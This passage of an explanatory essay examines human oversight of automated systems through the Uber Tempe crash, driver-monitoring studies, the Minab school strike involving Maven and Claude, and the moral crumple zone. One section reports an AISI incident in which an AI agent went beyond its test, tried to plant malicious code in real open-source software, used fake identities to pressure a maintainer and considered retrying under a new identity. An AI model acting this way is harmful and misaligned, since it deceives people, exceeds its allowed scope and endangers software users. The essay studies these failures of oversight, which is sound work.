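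| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle directly ahead, but holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | | Car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

The system detected Herzberg with plenty of time to stop the car, which would have taken 2.1 seconds at full braking. But each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been and treated her as a new object. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it consistently classified them as a pedestrian, which it never did with Herzberg.

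Uber knew that pedestrians jaywalked. It used motorized dummies to train its safety drivers for such encounters, and drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber therefore relied on the driver to deal with a foreseeable hazard that its software handled badly.

### The braking that Uber had disabled or limited

Uber had limited its system's braking in two ways. When avoiding a collision required hard braking, the system waited one second before acting, in case the alarm was false, and didn't alert the driver when the wait began. If the strongest braking Uber allowed could not prevent the collision, the system slowed the car gradually instead of braking hard to reduce the impact.

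Uber had also set Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its own safety features switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The warning came 2.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, and automatic braking began 1.4 seconds before it. The car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

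The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in a good result. The car was also traveling at about 43 mph, the highest speed at which the pedestrian feature was designed to work. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it. There is therefore good evidence that leaving Volvo's features on would at least have made the impact less severe.

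### What the driver did and what Uber did not check

The safety driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down toward the phone, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its records showed no such activity. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

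Uber originally put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. About five months before the crash, it gave both jobs to the driver. A new tablet had made recording easier, and using one person per car let Uber run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, used two people. A second person might have seen Herzberg, and might also have objected to the driver watching a television show.

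Each car had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. Uber could not say how often it spot-checked the video, but it usually did so after a report of a possible violation. These checks had identified 18 drivers who broke the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's video before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode and received a performance award.

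Uber's accident record gave little warning of the danger. Its cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of these, another vehicle had hit the test car, and in none had the test car hit a person. A random sample of the cabin video would have been more informative, because Uber could have used it to measure, before anyone was hurt, how often its drivers looked away.

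The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors. Automation complacency occurs when a person supervising a system monitors it inadequately, typically because it rarely fails. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

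When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had restored the second person, kept Volvo's safety features on and removed the one-second wait. It had also installed cameras that sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor when a driver looked away for several seconds. Each change addressed a weakness that investigators had found. But Uber made the changes all at once and limited tests to 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so no one can tell from its later record how much each one helped.

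### Drivers who watch the road and still crash

A camera that detects when drivers look away could help prevent crashes like the one in Tempe, but an experiment by Volvo suggests that looking at the road is not enough.

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) reports three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes. The vehicle ahead then changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag that the automation would not avoid. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. Explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's responsibilities did not prevent these crashes.

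The researchers attribute the crashes to mistaken expectations. The car had handled everything for half an hour, and some drivers apparently expected it to handle this situation too. A camera would have recorded them as attentive, because their mistake was not realizing that they needed to act.

People on a test track may assume that the researchers won't let them come to harm, and a garbage bag is less alarming than a pedestrian, so the failure rate on a public road could be lower. Because the experiment had only 76 drivers, even the test-track rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 39%. But unlike the Tempe investigation, the experiment also counted the drivers who avoided a crash.

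Drivers can also learn to satisfy a monitoring system without paying more attention. In a 2024 Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study, 14 people drove a Tesla with its Autopilot driver-assistance system for a month. Over time, they let fewer attention reminders escalate to stronger warnings, but they spent more of the time around each reminder looking away or doing something else. Counting only escalated warnings would have made these drivers look safer than they were.

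De Winter and other researchers suggest reversing the roles, so that the person drives and the computer takes control only when an eye tracker shows that the driver is distracted. This would spare people from supervising a machine that rarely fails, as at Penda Health, where the AI checks the clinician's decisions.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) reports at least 157 deaths, including 120 schoolchildren. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths.

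There is strong evidence that the United States carried out the strike, though it has not formally accepted responsibility. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports that a UN-backed fact-finding mission later found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a US war crime, and that the United States rejects this finding.

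Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported that in May the head of US Central Command, which ran the operation, said the Pentagon's own investigation was nearly finished. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by November 26, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Most public information about the role of AI therefore comes from unnamed officials. Many outlets also repeat the same few reports, so the number of articles making a claim does not show how well it has been confirmed.

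According to these reports, the error began with an outdated record. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the main US targeting database still listed it as a military site. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) reports that an intelligence analyst noticed changes there in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database. Satellite images had shown separating walls and a playground for years.

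The US military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images and other intelligence to help planners choose and rank targets. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. That pace does not show how long anyone spent checking each target, since many people could work at once and planners could have prepared targets earlier.

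Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* summarizes a September Bloomberg report that officials involved in the investigation blamed faulty intelligence, old images and heavy dependence on AI. Some Central Command staff had reportedly relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The officials also cited cuts to staff who worked on protecting civilians, and an order for an overwhelming initial assault that left less time to finalize targets.

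Palantir responded that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts, Palantir's and the officials', could be true. If staff relied on Maven for a check that Palantir had never agreed to provide, the software could have worked as designed while nobody did the check. Gaube and colleagues identified a similar danger in their hiring example, where each of two overseers might leave the job to the other.

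### The dispute over AI's role

Earlier reports had largely indicated that AI was not to blame. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, an Oman Observer reprint of a New York Times article, cited officials who said in March that the error was unlikely to have resulted from new technology. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported a similar view from former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign.

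These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because people can be responsible for bad data and still rely too much on software to find it. The March reports concern where the error came from, and nothing published so far shows that an AI system created the false record or independently decided to attack the school. The September report concerns why nobody caught the error.

Accounts of whether there were warnings are harder to reconcile. In July, three sources told CNN that the military's target-development platform had repeatedly warned users to recheck old intelligence, and that people had ignored them for the sake of "expediency," according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. If so, the platform gave people useful information and the problem was their decision to proceed. If staff instead took the absence of a warning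 from Maven as a sign that the record was sound, they may not have known that anything needed checking.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If commanders dismissed warnings under time pressure, the remedy is a rule that nobody can strike a target until someone has checked the record. If staff relied on Maven for a check it did not perform, the remedy is to tell them what it does not check, or to add the check. Both problems could have occurred, since the reports may describe different software or different people. After the strike, Palantir reportedly built tools to look for inconsistencies that human review might have missed, which suggests that Maven's earlier checks were limited.

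Reports also differ on the role of Claude, which was part of the system. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times article says that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Neither establishes that Claude contributed to the choice of this school.

The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing who reviewed the target, what they saw on the screen and whether they looked at recent images. It could also check a random sample of the other targets from the first day for outdated records to find out how common the problem was, which an investigation of one strike cannot show.

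### A reviewer who stopped an agent

In July 2026 a human reviewer stopped an AI agent from putting harmful code into a public software project. The agent was taking part in a cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes its investigation.

AISI set agents a simulated hacking challenge and deliberately gave them internet access. It also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure what the models could do. One agent, running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, went beyond the simulation and tried to add malicious code to real open-source software. It used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer recognized the code as malicious and rejected it. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

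The arrangement gave the maintainer several advantages over the safety driver in Tempe. The project would not include the code unless the maintainer accepted it, whereas the test car kept going if its driver did nothing. The maintainer had more than a few seconds to inspect the code. The maintainer also had no stake in the agent completing its task, unlike a developer who supervises a coding agent and wants the work finished.

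AISI nevertheless warns against relying on this kind of success. It says several attempts nearly succeeded, and that alert people, rather than technical safeguards, stopped them. A more capable agent might write code that looks harmless or invent a more convincing identity. How often reviewers catch such attempts then depends partly on how well the agent can deceive them. The experiments described earlier do not measure this, because the AI's errors in them were not attempts to mislead anyone.

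An agent can also try again. If reviewers catch 90% of malicious submissions and attempts are independent, they have only a 35% chance of catching all of ten attempts. In this case, when someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent considered continuing under a new identity. Technical limits on what the agent can reach would reduce the number of attempts that people have to catch.

AISI's oversight was slower than the maintainer's. The unsanctioned behavior began on July 25, but AISI noticed it on July 28, when general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving its systems. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch this test as it ran. Staff stopped the tests and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert. AISI has said it will restrict internet access more tightly and add real-time monitoring that can block actions outside a test's scope.

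The investigation covered all 122 runs of the challenge, including those in which nothing went wrong, so AISI could report how often incidents occurred. Agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations in 10 runs: 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This rate applies only to this test. Some runs had faulty instructions that made the challenge appear impossible without going beyond its intended scope, and AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behavior is elsewhere.

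AISI also could not establish whether the agent understood that its targets were real, and its early analysis found mixed evidence. An agent that mistakes real people for part of a test may need a different remedy from one that knows they are real and attacks anyway.

### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system causes harm, the person nearest to the failure often gets the blame, even if they had limited control over the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person's position a "moral crumple zone," after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

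One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Much of the blame fell on the control-room operators, who made mistakes partly because the information in the control room was misleading. A light led them to believe that a valve was closed when it was stuck open, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it.

In the Tempe case, the legal consequences fell on the safety driver. A county prosecutor found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

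Some of this blame was fair. The driver knew the rule against using a phone, had a clear view of the road and could have taken control at any time. A careful driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Her case therefore differs from that of the operators at Three Mile Island, who were trying to do their jobs with poor information.

Blaming the driver alone would be unfair, because Uber had already caught 18 drivers using phones and could foresee that some would stop paying attention. Bruce Landsberg, then the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote that Uber's managers had become complacent too, since they removed the second person from the car when the tests seemed to be going well. The driver can be at fault for watching television and Uber for leaving so little in place to protect others if she did, and neither's fault reduces the other's.

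Blaming the last person is fairest when they had the information, time and authority to prevent the harm, and when most conscientious people in their place would have done so. It would be much less fair to blame a driver in the Volvo experiment who watched the road, kept both hands on the wheel and still hit the object. Designers should expect a mistake that more than a quarter of drivers make under those conditions.

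Nobody outside the Minab investigation can yet apply this test to whoever gave the final approval. That person would deserve serious blame if they dismissed repeated warnings to recheck the target, but much less if they saw only a record marking the site as military, with no sign of the analyst's note. Central Command's statement that humans had the final say does not show which of these happened.

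Blame can also shift from people to the technology. After the strike, people quickly began to speculate about Claude's role, but Lawfare (2026) argues that the focus should be on the Defense Department. If the public blames an AI system, the officials who maintained the database, cut staff and set the schedule may escape scrutiny.

If the maintainer had accepted the malicious code in July, users of the software might have blamed the maintainer for letting it in. The maintainer had the authority to refuse the code but did not know about the government test and had never agreed to act as a safeguard for it. Most of the blame would have belonged to AISI, which gave the agent access to the internet without watching what it did there.
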